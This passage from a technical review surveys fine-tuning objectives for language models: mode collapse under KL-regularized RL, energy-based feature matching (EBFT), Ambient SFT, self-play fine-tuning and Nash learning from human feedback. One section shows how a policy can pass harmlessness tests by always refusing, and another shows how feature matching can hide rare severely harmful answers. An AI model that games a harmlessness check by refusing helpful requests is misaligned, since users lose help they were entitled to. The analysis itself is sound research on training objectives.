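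| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty made single attempts much more reliable, but it failed to solve 11 problems that the base model would have been expected to solve, given its success rate. On one problem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. With α = 0.25, the policy solved 15 more problems than GRPO in 256 attempts, but its pass@1 was eight points lower. The lemmas in GRPO's proofs were also less varied, with an entropy of 2.60, compared with 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 4.14 for the base model.

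Each test problem counts for half a percentage point of pass@256. The drop from 86.0% to 81.5% between α = 0.96 and 0.97 suggests that the figures are noisy, so the overall trend is clearer than any single comparison.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered target is sound and that the divergence causes the loss of variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the field's focus on reverse KL. But the table's result for GRPO with β = 0.1 weakens the case against reverse KL itself. This run also used reverse KL, with a target that is almost a filter, and scored within about a point of α = 0 on both measures. In this experiment, dropping the penalty did more damage than using reverse KL.

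### Is the target itself at fault?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) offer a different diagnosis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They point out that a KL penalty sets the shape of the target as well as the divergence that training minimises. They show that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target tends to be concentrated whichever KL the developer uses.

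The formula for the tilted distribution shows how this happens. For any two responses,

p(y)/p(y′) = ( a(y)/a(y′) ) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β )

If two correct responses earn the same reward, the exponential in their probability ratio equals 1, so a response that the base model gives 100 times less often than the other stays 100 times rarer at every β. The same is true in the filtered model. A forward KL penalty also keeps the ratio, because its target is β·a(y)/(c − r(y)). If the rewards differ slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.01, the better response's probability relative to the other increases by a factor of about 22,000.

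A KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero at the optimum, but that probability can still be too small for anyone to see the response. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out collapse in practice, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the common argument that it does.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method whose target covers all high-reward modes uniformly. One way to obtain a uniform target is to subtract β·ln a(y) from the reward of each accepted response, which cancels the base model's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. It worked with either direction of KL, both of which failed without it.

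The disagreement is partly about what counts as diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues see keeping the base model's proportions as the purpose of the filtered target, while GX-Chen and colleagues see those proportions as the problem. A uniform target makes sense for a puzzle with twenty correct answers, but much less for free text, where nearly every string that passes a harmlessness test is gibberish and only the base model's proportions keep the output readable.

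### Two proposals that change the training signal

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the average reward itself. They analyse a policy that picks one outcome directly, with one adjustable parameter per outcome. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the current average. Under gradient ascent, they show, the log-ratio of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

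π(i)·advantage(i) − π(j)·advantage(j)

Common outcomes gain probability faster than rare ones with the same reward. In the toy case, every harmless response starts with an advantage of 0.5, but the signal is 0.11 for response 2 and 0.05 for response 1. As failures disappear, the advantages shrink towards zero, so the ratio of response 2's probability to response 1's keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

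Whether this collapse occurs depends on how the gradient acts on the parameters as well as on the objective. Tan and Hong analysed an idealised form of training that maximises the same average reward but follows the natural gradient, and it leaves the ratio of two equally rewarded responses unchanged. This is a counterexample to Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is unavoidable whatever the optimisation algorithm.

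The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. The policy then converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The scaled reward is the DPG weight P(y)/π(y) with the reward as the score P, so in its ideal form the method minimises forward KL to a target that does not depend on the base model.

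The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of sampled responses. Sinha and colleagues added it to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems whose correct answers can all be listed. The table gives the share of those answers that each trained policy found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
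| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large. In a molecule-design task, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. But the gains depend on how many responses are sampled in each group. With groups of 4 instead of 16, the score on causal graphs was only 17.6%. The method also needs a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome. Without one, if every response in a group is worded differently, they all have the same estimated frequency and the scaling changes nothing.

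In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present DMPO, a method that keeps the usual reward and adds a second loss. For each group of sampled responses, they define a target in which each response's share is proportional to an exponential of its reward. The loss penalises the squared differences between these target shares and the policy's shares within the group. They describe it as an approximation to forward KL that avoids forward KL's unstable gradients.

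The approximation is loose. Li and colleagues compute the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token to avoid favouring short responses. Two 1,000-token responses with averages of −0.30 and −0.31 then have nearly equal shares, although one is 22,000 times as likely as the other under the policy. The loss can therefore be close to zero while the policy hardly ever produces some of the best responses. The loss also can't restore a solution that no longer appears in any group.

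They tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where a quality ratio compares the model's solution with a reference solver's.

| Benchmark | GRPO | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation from text, quality ratio | 40.1% | not given | 43.9% |
| Optimisation from images, quality ratio | 38.4% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Six mathematics tests, average accuracy | 42.5% | 40.2% | 44.5% |

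These gains are useful, but they don't show that variety caused them. The matching loss alone scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO, so the benefit came from combining the two. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's. Li and colleagues interpret that as confident, structured reasoning, but the quality ratio doesn't measure how many different solutions a policy can find.

### Separating the explanations

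With yes-or-no rewards, the tilted distribution makes every correct answer at least as likely as the base model does. A policy that matched it would therefore solve at least as many problems in 256 attempts, on average, as the base model. When a trained policy solves fewer, the target can't be the cause. Either the policy approximates the target poorly, or training lacked the penalty needed to define a unique target. GX-Chen and colleagues explain why rare correct answers never become as likely as common ones, which is a different failure. With graded rewards and a small β, the target itself can also drop good answers.

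The proposed remedies don't show how much each cause contributes, because inverse probability scaling changes the target and the divergence together. A cleaner experiment would vary them separately on problems whose correct answers can all be listed. It would train one policy with forward KL and one with reverse KL towards each of two targets, the filtered model and a uniform distribution over correct answers. Both targets would be softened slightly to keep reverse KL finite. If the divergence matters more, the forward-KL policy should produce more distinct correct answers than the reverse-KL policy under each target. If the target matters more, both policies trained towards the uniform distribution should produce more distinct correct answers than either policy trained towards the filtered model. MARA succeeds with either KL, which suggests that the target matters more, but in MARA the KL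 also acts as a penalty.

The path training takes is a third possible cause. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α from a low value during training. If the final policy keeps more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path matters. If it doesn't, the more likely cause is the optimum within the family of distributions the policy can represent. Dymetman's warm start was a small version of this test, and its result supported the path explanation.

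The benefit of variety also depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared penalties for moving away from the reference model and found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It attributes the difference to forward KL keeping more entropy than was useful for the task.

### When the filter tests for harmlessness

Suppose response 1 in the toy case is a refusal, responses 2 and 3 are helpful and harmless, and responses 4 and 5 are harmful. The filtered model refuses 20% of the time and helps the other 80%. A policy that always refuses passes every test, and it scores higher on J than the leaky policy once β falls below about 0.038. A refusal is also easy to learn, because nearly the same words fit any prompt. The pressure that leaves a theorem prover with a single proof can therefore lead an assistant to pass the tests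 by refusing instead of helping.

A divergence that protects variety would penalize a policy that always refuses, since that policy has lost every helpful answer, but it would also let some harmful answers through. Such errors matter more here than in mathematics, because Lean rejects a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, whereas a harmful answer may reach the person who asked. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that weaker adherence to constraints could be more concerning when the aim is to align a model's behaviour. A policy that always refuses gives 100% harmless answers, the same as the filtered model, so a developer can distinguish the two only by also measuring how often each answers harmless requests.

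## Can a model match human text in features instead of tokens?

A developer who has good example responses but no scorer can use the distribution behind those examples as the target. If most of the examples are helpful answers, a policy that always refuses won't match that distribution. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains toward this target token by token, by minimizing forward KL divergence. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), a method from March 2026, has the same target but compares features of generated passages with features of human ones.

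### Why a model drifts from its examples

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. When it writes a response, it continues from its own tokens. Suppose that at every step it has a 0.1% chance of choosing a token that no person would write there. This adds only 0.001 per token to the training loss, but 39% of 500-token responses will contain at least one such mistake. After a mistake, the model is continuing a text unlike any in its training data, so further mistakes become more likely. A model that matched the examples perfectly would not drift in this way, but real models always have some error.

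Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured the drift by tracking entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy stays roughly level throughout human text, but it rose with length in text generated by GPT-2 and an older type of network. Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) averaged 5,000 generated samples per model and found that, on encyclopedia articles and stories, entropy grew at similar rates in larger and smaller models.

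One early remedy was to score whole passages. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng and colleagues multiply the base model's probability by a learned factor:

P(y) = a(y) · exp(−E(y))

Deng and colleagues compute the energy E(y) with a second network, which reads the passage in both directions and is trained to distinguish human continuations from the base model's. With equal numbers of both in training, a perfect classifier's odds that a continuation is human are p(y)/a(y), where p is the human distribution and a is the base model's. If the factor exp(−E(y)) equals these odds, multiplying a(y) by it gives p(y).

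To generate text, the method draws 10,000 continuations from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E(y)). On news text, adding a 125-million-parameter energy network to a 203-million-parameter base model lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.6 to 14.6. An ordinary model with 408 million parameters reached 15.7. However, the method can only choose among texts the base model writes. If the base model is poor, the classifier can also succeed by spotting obvious flaws, without learning much about human text.

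### The feature-matching loss

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train the model itself instead of resampling its output. They take a context c, which is an example text up to some point, and compare the model's completions with the human one. A feature map turns the context and a completion y into a long list of numbers, φ(y). The loss is the squared distance between the model's average features and the human average:

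L_FM = average over c of ‖ E_π[φ(y)] − E_p[φ(y)] ‖²

Khalifa and colleagues' targets also fixed the averages of chosen features, but only a handful of them. Here there are thousands of features, and the desired averages come from the example text, separately for each context.

The human average is unknown, because a dataset usually has only one completion per context. Jelassi and colleagues therefore replace it with the features of that single completion, y_h:

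L_CFM = average over (c, y_h) of ‖ E_π[φ(y)] − φ(y_h) ‖²

This conditional loss is larger than L_FM by the variance of the human features. Training can't change that variance, so both losses have the same gradient. If a single feature is 0 in half of human completions and 1 in the other half, a model with the correct average of 0.5 has an L_FM of zero but an L_CFM of 0.25. A reported conditional loss therefore can't show how far a model is from a perfect match unless the variance is known.

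The variance also makes the evidence for drift harder to interpret. The conditional loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SFT rises as completions get longer. In their paper, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss never falls as length increases, and they acknowledge that even a perfect model would show some of the rise. In their blog post on the method, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, they call the rise a genuine calibration failure.

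The feature map is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. It reads the context and completion together, and Jelassi and colleagues record its activations at the last token, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth. They scale each of the three vectors to length 1 and concatenate them. They chose these depths because early layers hold low-level information, middle layers hold meaning and structure, and the last layers mostly serve next-token prediction.

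### The reward

Sampling tokens is not a differentiable operation, so EBFT uses a policy gradient. The model writes n completions of the same context, and completion j receives the reward

r_j = 2φ(y_j)·φ(y_h) − (2/(n−1)) · Σ φ(y_j)·φ(y_i)

where the sum runs over the other completions and the dot denotes a dot product, which is larger when two lists of features are more alike. The first part, the alignment term, rewards similarity to the human completion. The second, the diversity term, penalises similarity to the model's other completions.

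Suppose there are two features, and the human completion has the features (0.8, 0.6).

| Pair of samples | Completion | Alignment | Diversity penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | (1, 0) | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Different | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.92 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Identical | (0.6, 0.8), twice | 1.92 each | 2.00 each | −0.08 each |

In the mixed pair, the completion (0.6, 0.8) is closer to the human one and gets a higher reward than the other. But if both completions are (0.6, 0.8), each gets a lower reward than either completion in the mixed pair.

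With only two samples, the diversity penalty is the same for both, so its effect appears over many batches. On average, the reward for a completion is

2φ(y) · (human average − policy average)

Suppose a context has two continuations, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and people use the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the policy splits 90–10, the average rewards are −0.6 and +0.6, so training shifts probability to the second continuation, even though people use it less. Once the policy also splits 60–40, both rewards are zero. With the alignment term alone, the rewards would be 1.2 and 0.8 whatever the policy did, and the best policy would always give the first continuation. In experiments that halved or removed the diversity term and used no next-token loss, the model's cross-entropy on held-out text rose during training.

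A training step for programming data works as follows:

1. Mark a starting point every eight tokens along an example text.
2. Generate four completions of eight tokens from each point. A special attention mask lets the model do this for all the points in parallel.
3. Compute features for these completions and for the human text that follows each point.
4. Calculate the rewards, subtract a baseline based on the other completions, and update the policy. The feature network stays frozen.

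Developers can also add the ordinary next-token loss with a weight γ.

### Whitening

Some features vary together or have much larger values than others, so they could dominate the loss. Jelassi and colleagues therefore whiten the features. For each context, they average the matrix φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the sampled completions and multiply all features by the inverse square root of the result. With the exact average over the policy, the loss would be a lower bound on the χ² divergence, Σ (p(y) − π(y))²/π(y). When the two distributions are close, this divergence is about twice the forward KL, so whitened feature matching approximates the quantity that SFT minimises.

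In the experiments, however, the matrix came from only four completions, while there were thousands of features. Jelassi and colleagues prove that whitening then gives the features of any two different completions a dot product of zero. The diversity term therefore penalises only repeats, and two paraphrases of the same sentence count as fully diverse. The penalty is 1.33 for a completion that appears twice among the four and 2 for one that appears four times.

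The small sample also shrinks the alignment term. Jelassi and colleagues correct this by scaling the whitened features in that term to length 1, so alignment depends on how close a completion is relative to the other samples. In the two-feature example, the mixed pair's rewards become 0.85 and 1.81, and two identical copies get zero.

Every EBFT result in the paper's main comparisons uses whitening. Jelassi and colleagues note that the whitened procedure does not explicitly minimise any particular loss, so the theory for L_FM describes an idealised version of the procedure they ran.

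### Why the method is called energy-based

The name comes from a version of the loss with a KL penalty. Let m be the human average for a context, and minimise

‖ E_π[φ(y)] − m ‖² + β·KL(π‖a)

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't reduce the total, so the derivative has to be the same for every response:

2(E_π[φ] − m)·φ(y) + β·ln( π(y)/a(y) ) = constant

Solving for π gives

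π(y) = a(y)·exp( λ·φ(y) ) / Z, with λ = 2(m − E_π[φ])/β

This is a tilted distribution whose energy is −λ·φ(y). The exponent λ·φ(y) is the average EBFT reward divided by β, so the formula matches the RLHF target, except that here the reward depends on the policy. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that λ maximizes likelihood among tilts up to a certain size. Braverman and colleagues earlier used a tilt with a single feature, the text's log-probability, to correct the drift in entropy.

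With a penalty, the averages match exactly only if they already match in the base model, because an exact match would make λ zero and leave the base model unchanged. Suppose the base model splits 90–10 between the two continuations above and people split 60–40. The fine-tuned model gives the second continuation a share of 26% at β = 0.5 and 36% at β = 0.1, and the share approaches 40% as β shrinks to zero.

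Jelassi and colleagues did not use this KL penalty in their experiments. Without it, every distribution with the right feature averages minimises L_FM equally well. The next-token loss singles out the human distribution only when γ is above zero.

### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions, and Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. Both are very small models by current standards. They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For code, RLVR rewarded programs that passed all their unit tests. For translation, it rewarded a high BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation.

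| | Base model | SFT | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: accuracy, one attempt | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Code: solved within 16 attempts | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Code: cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Code: feature loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Translation: COMET score | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation: cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
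| Translation: feature loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

The code accuracies are averages over three benchmarks, and COMET is a learned measure of translation quality. Cross-entropy and feature loss are measured on held-out examples, and lower is better for both.

EBFT did at least as well as RLVR without running unit tests, and its model became better at predicting human text. But the comparison somewhat favours EBFT, because the table gives each method's best results and Jelassi and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for EBFT, four for SFT and two for RLVR. Their RLVR runs also had no KL penalty, which may explain part of RLVR's large rise in cross-entropy. When RLVR started from a model that had already been through one round of SFT, its cross-entropy on code was 0.389 instead of 0.774.

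EBFT achieved lower cross-entropy than SFT, which is surprising because SFT minimises cross-entropy directly. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to whitening's link with the χ² divergence. But the two methods have the same target, so EBFT's advantage on held-out text must come from how it trains and generalises. EBFT also used far more computing time. One pass through the programming data took about half an hour with SFT, 28 hours with RLVR and 36 hours with EBFT, whose code was not yet optimised.

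Developers can use EBFT where no verifier exists. On 40,000 samples of raw Python code, it raised single-attempt accuracy to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for SFT. The two models had almost the same cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and feature loss (0.320 and 0.321), so neither measure explains EBFT's higher accuracy in this experiment.

Changing γ between 0 and 0.1 affected how quickly cross-entropy fell but hardly changed accuracy. Some other methods that compare features can't work without the next-token loss. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) discusses LLM-JEPA, which adds a feature loss on the model's internal representations. Accuracy on one task was 70.4% with both losses, 57.3% with the next-token loss alone and 0% with the feature loss alone. EBFT avoids this failure because its reward acts directly on the probabilities of the text the model generates.

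Other ablations cast some doubt on whether EBFT matches meaning. Performance fell the most when whitening was removed or when features were averaged over all tokens instead of taken from the last one. Giving the feature network random weights reduced performance only modestly, and replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter network brought no gain. A random network has learned nothing about meaning, so much of the benefit seems to come from comparing generated passages with real ones in almost any feature space.

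The gains persisted in larger models. When each model used a copy of itself as the feature network, accuracy on the HumanEval programming test rose from 35% to 49% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 37% to 60% at 3 billion and from 55% to 69% at 7 billion.

### Ambient SFT

Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, relax token matching in a different way. Their method, Ambient SFT, still trains on human-written contexts, so it doesn't correct drift directly. It addresses the overfitting and forgetting that occur when developers fine-tune on a small dataset. For each token, the loss is

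−ln π(human token) + w·KL(a_T‖π_T)

where w is a weight, and a_T and π_T are the next-token distributions of the base model and the policy at sampling temperature T. This temperature is separate from β. It raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and renormalises, which flattens the distribution. At T = 2.5, a 9-to-1 preference between two tokens becomes about 2.4 to 1. Disagreements between the two models therefore cost less, and the policy can depart from the base model's exact preferences while keeping their rough shape. At T = 1 the second term is ordinary distillation from the base model, and as T grows without limit it disappears.

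Daras and colleagues prove that if the flattened distributions match exactly at any finite T, the original ones match too. The second term alone would therefore reproduce the base model, and it yields a different model only when combined with the first.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 instruction examples, using T = 2.5.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | Ambient SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 48.5 | 38.7 | 53.5 |
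| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 70.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 |

SFT taught the model to follow instructions but weakened its mathematics and knowledge. Ambient SFT avoided most of that damage, but the model followed instructions less well than it did after SFT. Choosing T separately for each source of training data raised the IFEval score to 78.6.

Much of the benefit comes simply from staying close to the base model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary distillation at T = 1 improved on SFT by 17.0% on average, compared with 20.3% for Ambient SFT. The higher temperature mattered more for reasoning, where distillation did 7.3% worse than SFT and Ambient SFT did 3.5% better. None of these benchmarks measured harmful output, and staying close to the base model could preserve its harmful behaviour along with its knowledge.

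### What equal averages leave open

Jelassi and colleagues argue that if the features are rich enough, a model can match their averages over human text only by matching the human distribution itself. They hypothesise that their own features are nearly rich enough.

Taken literally, the condition can't be met. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token completions, and a distribution can assign each a different probability. A few thousand averages can't determine that many probabilities. The features might still distinguish the distributions that real models produce, but that has to be tested.

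The undetected difference can be the most important one. The next example has two features, and every response's feature vector has length 1, as in each block of EBFT's feature map.

| Response | Features | Human text | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | (0.96, 0.28) | 50% | 0% |
| Direct answer | (0.96, −0.28) | 50% | 0% |
| Answer in between | (1, 0) | 0% | 98% |
| Severely harmful answer | (−1, 0) | 0% | 2% |

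Both distributions have average features of (0.96, 0), so the feature-matching loss is zero. Yet the human text is never harmful, while the model gives a severely harmful answer once in 50 responses. The features do distinguish the harmful answer from the human ones, placing it almost opposite them. But the loss compares only averages, and here the in-between answers offset the harmful ones. Without whitening, every response then has an average reward of zero. Even the harmful response gains as much reward for being unlike the model's other responses as it loses for being unlike human text.

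A next-token loss would rule out this model, which never gives the human answers, but it would do little to rule out a policy that follows the human distribution 95% of the time and this model 5% of the time. That policy's feature averages still match those of the human text exactly, and its forward KL from the human text is only 0.05, but it gives a severely harmful answer once in 1,000 responses.

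Harm can also go almost undetected without such an exact coincidence. If a policy copies the human distribution but replaces 1% of its responses with the harmful answer, the feature loss is only 0.0004, because the loss depends on the square of the change in the average. Adding the squares of the features as features would expose the 2% model above. But any fixed list of features leaves some differences undetected, and developers would need to know which of those differences involve harm. Even a perfect match would reproduce any harm or hidden traits in the example text.

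Jelassi and colleagues tested EBFT only on coding and translation. They did not measure harmful answers, refusals or resistance to adversarial prompts. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published safety evaluation of the method, although Lara and Domingo-Enrich report in a recorded talk, *New fine-tuning of language models*, that Microsoft already fine-tunes models with it internally. A first evaluation could train two copies of the same model on harmless conversations, one with SFT and one with EBFT, then count each copy's severe failures over many thousands of responses. If EBFT reduced the feature loss but not the number of severe failures, developers would know not to treat a low feature loss as evidence of safety.

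## What do game-theoretic methods take as their target?

Game-theoretic methods have the same target as supervised fine-tuning, which is the distribution the examples come from. Feature matching can't detect differences that leave the averages of its fixed features unchanged. Developers can instead train a second model, called a critic, to distinguish the policy's text from the examples. The policy and the critic play a game that ends when the critic can no longer distinguish them.

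Game-theoretic methods make two policies compete. Both respond to the same prompt, and the response that people prefer wins. The target is an equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The methods do not try to match example text.

### A divergence as a game against a critic

An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y)/p(y) over the target's responses. Every convex function is the upper edge of its tangent lines, so

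f(u) = max over t of ( t·u − f*(t) )

where −f*(t) is the height at which the tangent with slope t crosses the vertical axis. Choosing a slope T(y) for each response turns the divergence into

D_f(π‖p) = max over T of ( E_π[T(y)] − E_p[f*(T(y))] )

The function T, called the critic, gives high scores to responses that the policy writes too often. Training the critic to increase this quantity and the policy to reduce it creates a zero-sum game. The formula requires samples from the target but not their probabilities, so it suits a target that developers know only from examples. The best critic is T(y) = f′(π(y)/p(y)), which is the f-DPG pseudo-reward with its sign reversed. In f-DPG, developers calculate the ratio π(y)/p(y) from a score, whereas here the critic has to learn it.

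For total variation, the critic can give each response any score from −0.5 to 0.5, and f*(T) = T. Against the leaky policy in the five-response toy case, the best critic gives 0.5 to the two harmful responses and −0.5 to the others. The average score is −0.43 for the policy's responses and −0.50 for the filtered model's, and the difference, 0.07, is the total variation distance. A worse critic would give a smaller difference, so the difference can be small under a weak critic even when the policy is far from its target.

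Restricting the critic gives a related family of distances, called integral probability metrics:

max over allowed T of ( E_p[T(y)] − E_π[T(y)] )

If the critic can only compute a weighted sum of fixed features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the largest gap it can find between the two distributions' average scores is the distance between their average feature vectors. EBFT's feature-matching loss is the square of that distance. The model in the last section matched the human averages while giving a severely harmful answer once in 50 responses, so no such critic can distinguish its answers from human ones. An unrestricted critic would find a total variation distance of 1, because that model never gives any of the human answers.

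### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use one language model as both policy and critic. In each round of their method, SPIN, the current policy π_t writes a response y′ to every prompt in a dataset that also contains an example response y. The critic f learns to score the examples higher, by minimising

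ln( 1 + exp( −(f(y) − f(y′)) ) )

The next policy should earn a high score f(y) from the critic while staying close to π_t, with a KL penalty of weight λ. By the RLHF formula, that policy is π_t(y)·exp(f(y)/λ)/Z. Chen and colleagues restrict the critic to the form λ·ln(π(y)/π_t(y)), where π is the language model in training. The formula then gives π itself, so training the critic also produces the next policy. The result is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference model, where the example is always the preferred response and text sampled from π_t is the rejected one.

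The best critic's score is ln(p(y)/π_t(y)) plus a constant, so an exact round of training gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · ( p(y)/π_t(y) )^(1/λ) / Z

Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the first makes up 60% of the examples but 90% of the policy's responses. With λ = 1, one round brings the policy to 60%. With λ = 2, each round halves the gap in log-odds, so the share falls to 79% and then 70%. With λ below 0.5, each exact round overshoots and leaves the policy further from the target. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy equal to the target stays there, and that for any other policy some λ exists at which training changes it. This result does not guarantee that training reaches the target.

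The SPIN experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the same dataset. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains in each round. More supervised fine-tuning added at most about one point. After one round, SPIN roughly matched DPO training on 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

Chen and colleagues describe the target as human data and note that it limits performance. In this experiment, however, the examples came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI's models. The critic therefore rewarded resemblance to another AI system's text, including any harmful habits in it.

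### Two policies compete

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Averaging over the responses of two policies gives P(π ≻ π′), and the target is the policy with the best worst case:

π* = argmax over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) )

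Any policy ties with itself, so its worst-case win rate can't be better than 50%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy achieves 50%. When both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

This target exists even when no reward could describe people's preferences. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people each have a consistent ranking of three responses.

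| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose three labellers rank responses A, B and C, and two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward agreeing with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no such cycle. They also show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if there are at least three labellers and their rankings follow a standard random model. That result covers cycles anywhere among the possible responses, and whether cycles are common among the few responses a model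 is likely to give is an empirical question.

In the three-person example, the equilibrium policy gives each response one third of the time. Every response wins half of its comparisons against this mixture on average, counting a tie with itself as half a win: (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same number of comparisons for each pair would give all three responses the same reward. But if most comparisons involved A, C would get the highest reward because it usually beats A. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned rewards depend on which responses the labellers compare. An ideal preference model would be the same whichever responses they compared.

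The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. In another example, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. Reward maximisation without a penalty would always give the first response. A slight shift in the population the other way would make it always give the second, while the equilibrium would barely move. A KL penalty would soften that jump, so part of the equilibrium's advantage comes from comparing it with unpenalised reward maximisation.

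### A tilt that depends on itself

Munos and colleagues also add a penalty for leaving the base model:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π‖a) + τ·KL(π′‖a)

The weight τ has the same role as β in RLHF. For a fixed opponent π′, the first player's problem is ordinary RLHF with P(y ≻ π′) as the reward, so its best policy is the base model tilted by that reward. At equilibrium, both players use the same policy, and each is the best reply to the other. Replacing π′ with π gives

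π(y) = a(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ ) / Z

The equilibrium is a tilted distribution whose reward depends on the distribution itself. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists use to model players who are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

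In the three-response cycle, a uniform base model leads to a uniform equilibrium at every τ. If the base model produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is about 47% A, 17% B and 35% C. C's probability rises because it beats A, the most common response, and B's falls because it loses to A.

With only two responses, the dependence cancels. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response and the base model gives both equally often. The first response wins with probability 0.5·π₁ + 0.6·π₂ against the policy, and the second with probability 0.4·π₁ + 0.5·π₂. The difference is always 0.1, so

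π₁ = σ(0.1/τ)

The policy gives the first response 52.5% of the time at τ = 1, 73.1% at τ = 0.1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.02. Without a penalty, it always gives the first response.

Even when a Bradley–Terry reward describes preferences perfectly, maximising the reward and solving the preference game can lead to different policies when some policies are ruled out. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. Without restrictions, always giving the second response would be best under both objectives, but here the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from mixing the first two. Always giving the third response has an average reward of 0.69, but people prefer it to the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons.

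### How Nash mirror descent finds the equilibrium

If each new policy were simply the best reply to the previous one, training on the cycle would go from A to C to B and back to A. With many standard algorithms, the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium while the current policy keeps circling. Storing every past version of a large language model would be expensive, so Munos and colleagues designed Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD), in which the current policy itself converges. Each step has two parts:

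1. Mix the current policy with the base model: m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · a(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. Tilt the mixture towards responses that beat it: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) · exp( η·P(y ≻ m) ).

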